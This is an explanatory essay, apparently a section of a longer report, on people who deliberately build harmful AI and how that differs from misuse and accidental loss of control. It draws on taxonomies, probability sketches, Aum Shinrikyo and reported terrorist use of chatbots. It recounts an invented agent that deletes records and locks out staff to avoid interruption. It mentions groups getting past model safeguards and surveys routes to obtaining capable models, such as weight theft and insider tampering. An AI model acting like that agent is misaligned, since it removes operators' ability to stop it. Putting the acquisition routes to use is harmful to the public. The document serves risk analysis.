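# AI built to do harm: malicious makers, and how the risk differs from accidental loss of control

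## What it means to build a harmful AI on purpose

A malicious maker is a person or group that trains, modifies or sets up an AI system in order to cause harm. A malicious user, by contrast, asks someone else's AI system for help in causing harm. In accidental loss of control, an AI system acts harmfully against the intent of the people who built and run it, and they cannot readily stop it. These cases differ in who did what to the system and at what stage, so we begin with how AI systems are made.

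### From raw data to a working agent

A system such as ChatGPT is built around a model, a large network of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. An algorithm, not a person, sets the weights during training by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. The final weights make up the model, so anyone who has them can run it and change it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers usually build a model. Developers first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data, and some remove dangerous knowledge at this point. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This processing power is called compute, and researchers count training compute in single arithmetic operations,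 or FLOP. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will help in a hospital. They may also reward outputs they like and penalise outputs they don't. The same methods that teach a model to write better code can teach it to refuse a request for help with a crime. They work just as well for other aims, including harmful ones.

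One safeguard is the refusals trained into a model's weights. Developers also add separate software around the model: filters, which check what goes in and what comes out, and monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns of use.

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and people use it over the internet, so the provider can filter requests and close accounts. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't filter or monitor its use. Keeping a model hosted is therefore an access measure, meaning any rule or technique that limits who can obtain or use a dangerous capability.

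The last step turns a model into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools with little human direction. Someone wraps the model in additional software, connects it to tools, grants it permissions and gives it a goal. This requires no further training, so the definition of a malicious maker includes people who only set a system up. A person who builds an agent around a hosted model is both a user and a maker, since he relies on the provider's system for every request and also builds the software that acts on its answers.

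### Three intents

A system's developer and user each want something from it. The system may also have aims of its own, where "aims" means tendencies left by training and implies nothing about an inner life. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how such a tendency can arise. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had wanted that, but "go to this place" fitted the training data as well as "get the coin" did.

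In ordinary use, the developer's intent, the user's intent and the system's tendencies roughly agree. A malicious user wants something the developer does not, and in accidental loss of control the system tends toward something neither of them wants. With a malicious maker, all three may agree, because the same person builds the system to do harm and runs it, and the system does what that person wants.

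Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developer or operator wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use a narrow technical definition like this one and conclude that an aligned system will work towards bad outcomes if the people it answers to have malicious goals. They also argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because nobody could steer the system well enough to carry out a plan. Their argument is mainly about hypothetical future systems that outperform people at all intellectual work, but the point about definitions also applies to present systems.

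Bengio and colleagues define misalignment more broadly. They call a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A malicious maker's system is then misaligned with society but aligned with its maker, so two writers can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether to call it aligned. Bengio and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by treating separately the case in which someone designs or instructs a system to undermine human control.

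Nothing has to go wrong inside a system for a person to do harm with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a schematic formula for what the person gains:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI system, and $X$ is the outside access available to the two together. The function $f_{\text{amp}}$ has no specified form, so the formula can't be used to make numerical predictions. It is useful for separating the factors, since a very capable system may add little for an expert or for someone who lacks the access the task requires. The gain is usually called uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the means they already had. In an invented example, if someone had a 2% chance of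 success without the system and a 5% chance with it, the uplift would be three percentage points.

### The gap in the developer's definitions

The most careful published definitions in this area come from the AI developer Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company plans to prevent severe harm from advanced AI and sorts the risks into four areas.

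- **Misuse**: a user intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. Using includes asking, modifying and deploying.
- **Misalignment**: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer.
- **Mistakes**: the system causes harm that the developer did not intend, without knowing that it would. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because nobody had told it the line needed maintenance.
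- **Structural risks**: harm that no person or system intends grows out of the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, as when societies hand over more and more decisions to machines.

"Knowingly" has a technical meaning in the second definition. Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing something if the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training process, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if it could not put it into words. If a system tells a joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, that is a mistake, because the system had no information about the funeral.

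A developer who builds an AI to do harm fits none of the four risk areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The definitions of misuse and misalignment both include the phrase "against the intent of the developer". If the developer wants the harm, neither a user nor a system that causes it is acting against that intent, so the harm is neither misuse nor misalignment. It is also not a mistake, which requires consequences the developer did not intend, or a structural risk, which requires that nobody intended them.

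Shah and colleagues write that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They chose these areas to group risks that call for similar countermeasures. Developers carry out the countermeasures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and guarding the weights. A developer who wants the harm will do none of these, or will do them only to keep rivals out.

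How much DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out depends on who counts as the developer. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to cause harm is a malicious maker. By DeepMind's definition he is also misusing the model, provided that the company that released it objects to what he does. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users who can fine-tune a model, or who have open or leaked weights, are in a similar position to its designers. If he counts as the developer of the altered model, it behaves as its developer intends and the definition no longer applies. On either reading, the definition excludes someone who trains a harmful model from scratch, and an established laboratory whose leaders or government decide to use its models for harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss misuse by designers separately and call it the most straightforward scenario.

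An older definition, written by Brundage and colleagues in 2018 and quoted by Shah and colleagues, has no such gap. It covers anyone who deploys AI or compromises an AI system to undermine the security of others, whatever the developer wants. But it groups people who ask a chatbot for help with people who build a harmful AI themselves, although the chatbot's provider can refuse the first group and may never hear of the second.

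The common division between AI safety and AI security leaves out the malicious maker. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm, and security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper compares the two to protecting a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, reveals accidental corruption, but an adversary who changes the text can compute a new checksum, so guarding against deliberate changes requires a secret key. The distinction is useful, but both definitions assume a system worth protecting. A malicious maker's system could meet both, because the harm it does is intended and it may be very well defended against interference, including by people trying to stop it.

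### Yampolskiy's matrix

A scheme from ten years earlier does include malicious makers. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and by stage. He distinguished three external causes (purpose, mistake and environment) and one internal cause, changes that originate in the system itself. Each can operate before or after deployment, which gives eight categories.

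| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | (a) Someone designs the system to do harm, or sabotages it during development | (b) Someone gives a safe system harmful orders, feeds it lies or hacks it |
| By mistake | (c) Designers leave bugs in it, or give it goals that differ from what they wanted | (d) Hidden faults come to light, or the system misreads a command |
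| Environment | (e) The system arrives complete from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | (f) A hardware defect or a cosmic ray flips a bit |
| Independently | (g) A system that improves itself acquires goals of its own | (h) A self-improving system, by now superhuman, discards its built-in restraints |

The malicious maker belongs in cell (a) and the malicious user in cell (b). Accidental loss of control covers the cases in (c), (d), (g) and (h) where the people in charge cannot readily stop what follows. A misread command that an operator cancels a second later is only a fault. The environmental cells could in principle also lead to loss of control, though Yampolskiy considers the flipped bit highly unlikely.

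Cell (a) does not match malicious makers exactly. It also includes saboteurs, such as a programmer or outside hacker who corrupts a well-meaning developer's project. Hackers who alter a finished system to cause harm are in cell (b), although they are doing a maker's work. A harder problem is that the matrix allows only one moment of deployment per system, while an open-weight model has one for each person who downloads and adapts it. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model to cause harm is in (b) from the point of view of the company that released it, but in (a) from his own, because he has not yet deployed the harmful version. Yampolskiy concedes that dangerous properties can enter both before and after deployment and that many problems would fit several cells.

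He also saw that "malevolent" depends on who is judging. A system that enforces one society's law exactly as its designers wished may look evil to another society. He considered how to distinguish a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon an important research problem. The definition of a malicious maker has the same problem when armed forces are involved.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) still uses axes close to Yampolskiy's. It sorts risks by entity (human or AI), by intent, and by timing (before or after deployment). By March 2026 its database held 1,725 risks drawn from 74 published frameworks. In 21% of the coded risks, the source either left unclear whether a human or an AI was the cause or described an interaction between the two.

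### One kind of damage, three causes

The cause can be hard to identify from the outcome. In one invented example, a freight company loses its delivery records overnight, so its lorries in one region stand idle for four days. The three accounts of how this happened are also invented.

In the first account, a dismissed employee tells a hosted model that he is testing the company's defences. The model helps him write software that erases the records, and he runs the software himself. He is a malicious user, and the model's provider forbids what he does.

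In the second case, he downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on examples of the behaviour he wants, connects it to software tools and gives it the goal of wiping the records. The agent then wipes them while he sleeps. He is a malicious maker, and his system has worked as he intended.

The third case is an accidental loss of control on a small scale, and nobody in it bears a grudge. The company runs an agent to cut its storage costs, and training has left the agent with a tendency to pursue its target regardless of obstacles. It deletes the records and, because interruptions would slow it down, locks out the staff who could stop it. They need until morning to get back in.

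An investigator finds the same empty database in each case. To work out which explanation is right, she needs the conversation stored by the provider, the examples used for fine-tuning, or the goal the agent was given and the log of its actions. If a malicious maker was responsible, much of that evidence is on his own computer.

### A subject of its own

Deliberate design was one of the eight cells in Yampolskiy's matrix. A year later, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) devoted a whole paper to it, *Unethical Research*. They divided the ways a system can become malevolent into those the designer intends and those the designer does not, and covered only the intended ones. They wrote that hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make a safe machine, but that to their knowledge nobody had published on how to design a malevolent one.

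Their justification came from computer security, where researchers publish attacks so that others can build defences. They held back any detail that would help an attacker, was not already obvious and could not be fixed quickly. Their paper discussed conditions that favour building a malevolent AI, including secrecy and a lack of outside oversight, and listed people who might attempt it, from militaries to doomsday cults. Yampolskiy retold the work for general readers under an alarming headline that overstated it, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*.

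## Who would want to build one, and how many could

Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven groups that might deliberately build a harmful AI: militaries, governments, corporations, villains who want to rule the world, hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking suicide by AI, psychopaths who want a place in the history books, criminals, people who deny that AI is dangerous, and unethical safety researchers who need funding. They call the list far from comprehensive. It mixes organisations with states of mind, and it doesn't show how much damage each maker would want. Sorting makers by aim helps show this, because only some aims give a maker a reason to stop.

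| Maker | Typical aim | Harm the aim calls for |
|---|---|---|
| States and their armed forces | Dominance, deterrence, control of a population | Limited: they need a country to govern afterwards |
| Criminals, including companies that break the law | Money, ruined competitors | Limited: somebody has to be able to pay |
| Groups with political demands | Territory, a change of government | Usually limited: they need supporters |
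| Apocalyptic cults | The end of the world | Unlimited in doctrine |
| Lone attackers | Revenge, fame, their own death | Anything from one building to everyone |
| People who want AI to replace humanity | A successor to the human species | Unlimited if they use force, which few propose |

Pistono and Yampolskiy's list leaves out groups with political demands and people who want AI to replace humanity. The table leaves out two of their entries. One is the person who ignores precautions to show that AI is harmless, since any harm that person caused would be accidental. The other is the unethical safety researcher, who wants a scare big enough to bring in grants but has strong reason to limit it.

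### Aims with a limit and aims without one

Most terrorism has a limited aim. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote in 1975 that terrorists want "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". A group with demands needs sympathisers and somebody to negotiate with, and indiscriminate killing puts both at risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jenkins wrote that many terrorists now wanted both a large audience and many deaths. But al-Qaeda still had political goals that human extinction would not have advanced.

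Researchers have paid much less attention to people who would want to do unlimited harm. The philosopher Phil Torres, who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, has asked who would press a button that destroyed the world, in work that includes *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018). A dictator or an ordinary terrorist would not press it. Some apocalyptic believers might, because they see catastrophe as the way to paradise. Some radical environmentalists might too. The Gaia Liberation Front, a tiny group of the 1990s, openly called for human extinction. Someone who thinks ethics is only about reducing suffering might conclude that an empty world is best, though philosophers usually raise that conclusion as an objection to the view.

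Other attackers hate everyone. One of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 had written that no one should survive. They used guns and bombs, most of which failed to go off, and killed 13 people. This group matters in a discussion of AI because such attackers want to kill far more people than they can.

People who would welcome AI replacing humanity are harder to classify. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for AI to take over from them and not resist it. He proposes no violence, and someone who expects AI to replace humanity peacefully is not a malicious maker. But a believer who lost patience and turned to force would have no reason to spare anyone.

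### When one person is enough

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*, published the essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in the months after ChatGPT's release. He argues that AI could give someone who wants to kill everyone the means to do it. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far faster than anyone. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so once they know the principles behind superhuman AI, somebody could build a superhuman system whose goals leave out human welfare. Bengio calls such a system potentially rogue, meaning it could act on its own in ways catastrophic for a large part of humanity.

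Bengio concedes that a rogue AI could be possible and still never be built, but he thinks the fastest route to one is for someone with the right skills to build it on purpose. Anger, hatred and psychosis already drive people to violence. The damage is limited because these conditions are fairly rare and individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A public recipe for a rogue AI would give them the means, and even if such people remained rare, one or a few who were genocidal would be enough. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge capital and expertise and destroy one city or region per bomb, while giving an AI system its goal may take no more than a sentence of ordinary language.

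The argument depends heavily on many people being able to follow the recipe. If following it takes a large data centre, only a few organisations can do so, however widely it circulates. Bengio's argument applies only if the code and hardware come within reach of many people. He also says little about opposition from others, who would want to stop a genocidal person's system and would have AI systems of their own, some perhaps stronger. One person is enough to make an attempt, but its success would depend on the systems everyone else has.

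Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, had already made a similar argument about technology in general. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, whose effects are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom calls the few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic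 residual".

Bostrom's best-known illustration is nuclear weapons, which turned out to need scarce materials and large industrial plants. Physicists did not know that before they did the research. If people could have made such a bomb at home from common materials, a very small number of people willing to use it could have destroyed one city after another. A public recipe for building Bengio's rogue AI cheaply would be the same kind of black ball. The hypothesis is hard to test, because a civilisation that has drawn only white and grey balls has learnt little about what remains in the urn. It matters a good deal whether Bostrom is right, because his proposed remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, are drastic.

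### The chance that somebody tries

Bengio and Bostrom both rely on the fact that a small probability adds up over many people. Suppose that $N$ people are able to build a harmful system and that each has the same probability $p$ of trying in a given year. One person refrains with probability $1-p$. If their decisions are independent, all of them refrain with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one attempt is

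$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each capable person had a 0.1% chance $p$ of making an attempt in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attempt that year would be $1-0.999^{10}$, or about 1%, with ten such people, 9.5% with a hundred, and 63% with a thousand. A thousand people would average one attempt a year, but some years would have several and others none. Adding years has the same effect as adding people, so the chance of at least one attempt by ten people over ten years is also 9.5%.

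These decisions are not independent, because people follow the same news, join the same movements and copy one another's attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nobody would try in nine years out of ten, but in the other year a shared provocation gives each of the thousand people a 1% chance of trying. Each person's average chance is still 0.1% a year. But the chance of at least one attempt in any given year falls from 63% to about 10%, because the attempts are concentrated in the bad year. There would be about ten attempts that year, which the authorities might find harder to deal with than one a year for a decade.

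The assumption that $p$ is the same for everyone is also wrong. If 999 of the thousand people would never try and one certainly will, the average is still 0.1% but the chance of an attempt is 100%. A bigger problem is that $p$ probably changes as $N$ grows. The first ten people able to build a dangerous system are likely to work at a few laboratories, where colleagues know them and employers can watch them. The next thousand may have no such oversight. On the other hand, if building the system still takes years of study, those who finish may have more to lose than most.

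Another invented example shows why the overlap between motive and skill matters. If one person in ten million wanted to kill everybody, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. If one person in 10,000 had the skill to do it, and skill were unrelated to motive, the expected number with both would be 0.08, so there would most likely be nobody. If AI gave the skill to half of humanity and motives stayed the same, the expected number would be 400.

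If each of $N$ people makes an attempt with probability $p$, and each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-ps)^N$. For illustration, if $p$ is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of a thousand people tries is about 63%, but if $s$ is 5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 5%. Nobody has measured $p$ or $s$ for building a catastrophic AI, so the nearest evidence comes from people who tried to kill on a large scale by other means.

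### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, had an apocalyptic doctrine and assets that some estimates put as high as a billion dollars. It had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and it recruited graduates in chemistry, biology and medicine. Japanese law gave registered religions wide protection, so for years the police largely left it alone.

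The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo turned to weapons around 1990, after its leader, Shoko Asahara, and other members stood for parliament and lost badly. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. They describe a biological programme that failed repeatedly. Members released what they believed were deadly agents in and around Tokyo but killed nobody. The movement had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and eight people eventually died. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

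That is a terrible toll, but a small one for a group that had such resources and wanted to bring on the end of the world. Danzig and colleagues found that Asahara's authority got the projects started and funded, but also distorted how members developed the weapons and judged the results. The group also struggled to spread the agents effectively. The researchers still warn against taking comfort from the failures, because failures came before the successes and accidents did not deter the group. They compare living with such groups to playing Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

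The attacks had narrower aims than the doctrine. The targets at Matsumoto included judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group, and members carried out the subway attack to disrupt an expected police raid. Sorting makers by aim can therefore mislead, since a group with an unlimited aim may use its weapons for limited ones. Aum's record also suggests that $s$ in the formula was low for this kind of weapon, even with money and trained staff. But the same people kept trying and learnt as they went, so their attempts weren't independent and their chance of success wasn't fixed.

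People with the skill to kill many others rarely want to, but there are exceptions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Airline pilots are a large group who could each kill a hundred or more strangers. Employers and doctors screen them, and almost none ever kill anyone deliberately. But in 2015 a co-pilot at the German airline Germanwings flew his plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board, including himself. His case is the closest real parallel to the suicidal maker on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list.

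AI may change how often motive and skill coincide. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes people who tried to misuse its Claude models, Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since skilled ones hide their purposes. That fits the older pattern of motive without skill. But Anthropic also says that in computer attacks, AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state operations and single operators, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it.

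### What violent groups do with AI now

Wells (2024) reported in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* that by March 2024 some violent extremists had begun to customise simple chatbots. But he judged that a fully working "terrorist GPT" for radicalising and recruiting people would take more computing power and skill than most such groups had. Later evidence is mainly about groups using systems that other people built.

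Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors how terrorists use technology, has documented more than 30 public cases in which attackers or extremists used AI as an operational assistant. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, relayed the count. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily cause these deaths, since an attacker who consulted a chatbot might have killed as many people without one.

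The most detailed evidence about a single group comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, which has split into two rival factions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her both factions used commercial systems such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to identify captured military equipment, fix weapons, and plan and review attacks. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, and had learnt with AI's help that 20 men were sometimes enough.

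Both factions also set up special AI units behind the front line to manage accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up to these units. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives came to train commanders of the faction aligned with Islamic State, and about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The Decoder reports in *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* that Islamic State has offered training in writing prompts and getting past safeguards since 2023.

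Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she does not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Her evidence comes from the recollections of former members, who could not compare the same attack with and without AI. Some of them said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI has stayed conventional. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich writes that such cases have not reached the threshold of catastrophe, but that small gains can build up into new abilities. For example, former members told her that AI was important in learning to arm drones.

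*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, is more sceptical. It accepts that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient and larger in scale, but finds limited evidence that they significantly improve operational capability. Juelich's interviews are strong evidence that a group has adopted AI but don't reliably show how much it gained, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

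Anthropic describes a more technically ambitious case, in which a cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers to write guidance software. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude to help find out why.

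Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that runs without Claude. Anthropic does not name the group, but Zee News's *Inside the Anthropic report* says the details suggest the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls northern Yemen. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) also places the cell in Houthi-held territory. The attribution is plausible but rests on circumstantial evidence. If it is correct, the cell belonged to a force of an estimated 350,000 fighters that governs a capital city, so it was more like a state programme than the work of a small group.

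The Boko Haram fighters and the engineers in Yemen were malicious users. They asked other people's models questions and gave them programming tasks for their work on bombs and rockets, but they didn't build AI systems of their own. Some others in Anthropic's report were makers as well as users. A Russian espionage group, for instance, set up agents that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it.

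The closest case to a small group building harmful AI is a Russia-based freelance team that tried to build a swarm of armed drones. The team used Claude to write the core software and trained its own image classifier on footage of fighting in Ukraine to tell enemy targets from friendly ones. In its design, a small onboard language model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team had got as far as simulations and tests on real circuit boards. It claimed to have Russian government funding, which Anthropic could not verify, so it is unclear whether the team was independent of the state.

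Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what people do with its own models. A maker who fine-tunes an open-weight model on his own computer never has to contact the company, so the small number of makers in its report is weak evidence of how many there are. The report also describes a surveillance platform that someone built for a state intelligence service in Mali, using Claude for design and engineering. The platform was designed to cover all three national mobile networks and ran entirely on local models. Anthropic banned the builder's account, but that had no effect on the finished platform.

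## How a small group could obtain a capable model

A malicious maker who wants a system beyond any provider's reach, like the Mali platform, needs his own capable model or secret control over someone else's. He could train a model, download one, steal one, copy a hosted one by training on its answers, or tamper with one while working for its developer. The table gives rough judgements for models near the frontier.

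| Route | Money | Skill | Time | Exposure to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model from scratch | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | A team of specialists | Months to years | High: someone has to supply thousands of chips |
| Download an open-weight model | Nothing for the file, but a lot to run the largest | Low for small models, high for the largest | Hours | Very low |
| Steal weights | Hard to estimate | Very high, unless an insider helps | Probably months of preparation | High: the owner is watching for it |
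| Copy a hosted model through its outputs | From hundreds of dollars for a narrow skill to millions for a broad one | Moderate | Days to months | Moderate: the provider receives every request |
| Tamper with a model as an insider | Little | High, plus a job with the right access | Possibly years | Moderate: colleagues and logs |

### The price of training

Companies mostly don't disclose how much compute they use to train their best models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and that xAI trained Grok 4 with about $5 \times 10^{26}$, but it labels both estimates speculative. Both models came out in the summer of 2025, and Epoch AI gives no figure for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, it gives $9.7 \times 10^{24}$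 FLOP, about a seventh of the GPT-5 figure.

Published prices are even scarcer. DeepSeek gave one in its technical report on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3 (2024), putting the final training run at $5.6 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that this run took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At the same price per operation, V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million, GPT-5 about $110 million and Grok 4 about $850 million. These conversions are crude, because companies use different chips and pay different prices for them. They also cover only the final run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Still, they are broadly in line with the estimate by Bengio and colleagues for a leading system.

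Aum Shinrikyo could probably have paid for a run like V4-Pro's, but very few other violent groups could. A group with enough money may still lack the skill, as Aum's biological programme showed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that training with large amounts of compute is a hard engineering problem, so access to chips alone does not guarantee a powerful model. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips for roughly two months, and a group that tried to rent as many would draw attention, because it would have to explain why to a cloud company.

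### How a fixed capability gets cheaper

The cost of reaching any given level of performance falls over time. Pilz and colleagues trace the fall to two causes: chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer operations. They write the relationship as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here $i$ is the money spent on compute, $f_h$ converts the money into operations, and $f_a$ converts the operations into performance $p$. Both functions improve from year to year. Training a program to sort the photographs in a standard test set with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

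Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the biggest spenders. Tucker and colleagues had earlier described the same two effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which dealt with how much data training requires. Together, the two effects imply that dangerous capabilities should appear first in the models of the largest developers and then spread.

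Suppose that training a certain model costs $100 million today, an invented figure, and that the cost falls by a factor of $r$ every year. The number of years until it costs $1 million is

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}$$

If the cost of training a given model falls threefold each year, it takes about 4.2 years to fall a hundredfold. At sixfold a year it takes 2.6 years, and at sixteenfold 1.7. This fall in cost lets smaller groups train the model, which is called the access effect. By the same date, a company that still spends $100 million will get a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. This is called the performance effect, and it keeps the company well ahead of the group that has just managed to train the old model.

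The evidence for the three rates varies widely in quality. The threefold rate is supported by a direct example. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of a little over threefold a year, though it relies on a company's claim about its own product.

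*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates more broadly that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Better methods alone would then divide the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that AI chips deliver twice as many operations per dollar every two years. Together, these trends would divide the cost of reaching a given performance by a factor of 2.6 to 7.5 each year, with a central value of about four. A sixfold yearly fall is possible on these figures, but it is towards the top of the range.

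The sixteenfold yearly drop in the training compute needed for a given capability, equivalent to a halving every three months, is an assumption, not a measured trend. Some pairs of models suggest an even faster drop. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 has the same capability score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, but used about an eighth of the estimated training compute. However, the two companies may have differed in efficiency from the start, and the later company can learn from the earlier model. A single pair can't separate those explanations from general progress.

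A lead at the frontier also gives less protection than it seems to. Pilz and colleagues observe that progress stops mattering once performance on a task reaches a ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. If some attack needs only a certain level of capability, a maker who reaches that level has enough for the attack, however far ahead the leading companies are by then. Their lead helps other people only if someone uses the extra time, or the stronger models, for defence.

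### Waiting for somebody else's model

A malicious maker doesn't have to wait for training to become cheap, because some companies give away models they have trained. If he downloads the best of these open-weight models, it will be less capable than the best closed one.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Both numbers may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best.

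A maker planning a computer attack would care more about a model's skill at such attacks. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models on this skill by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few of them, and they contain no active defenders.

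It is still unclear from later measurements whether the gap is closing. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model, by then GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. This does not necessarily mean the gap had widened since July, because the index uses different tests from AISI's and some of its scores are based on only a few of its tests.

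The newest general figure is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a score that a closed model first reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Most of the major releases he lists were two to six months behind at launch. He compared them only with publicly available closed models, so companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

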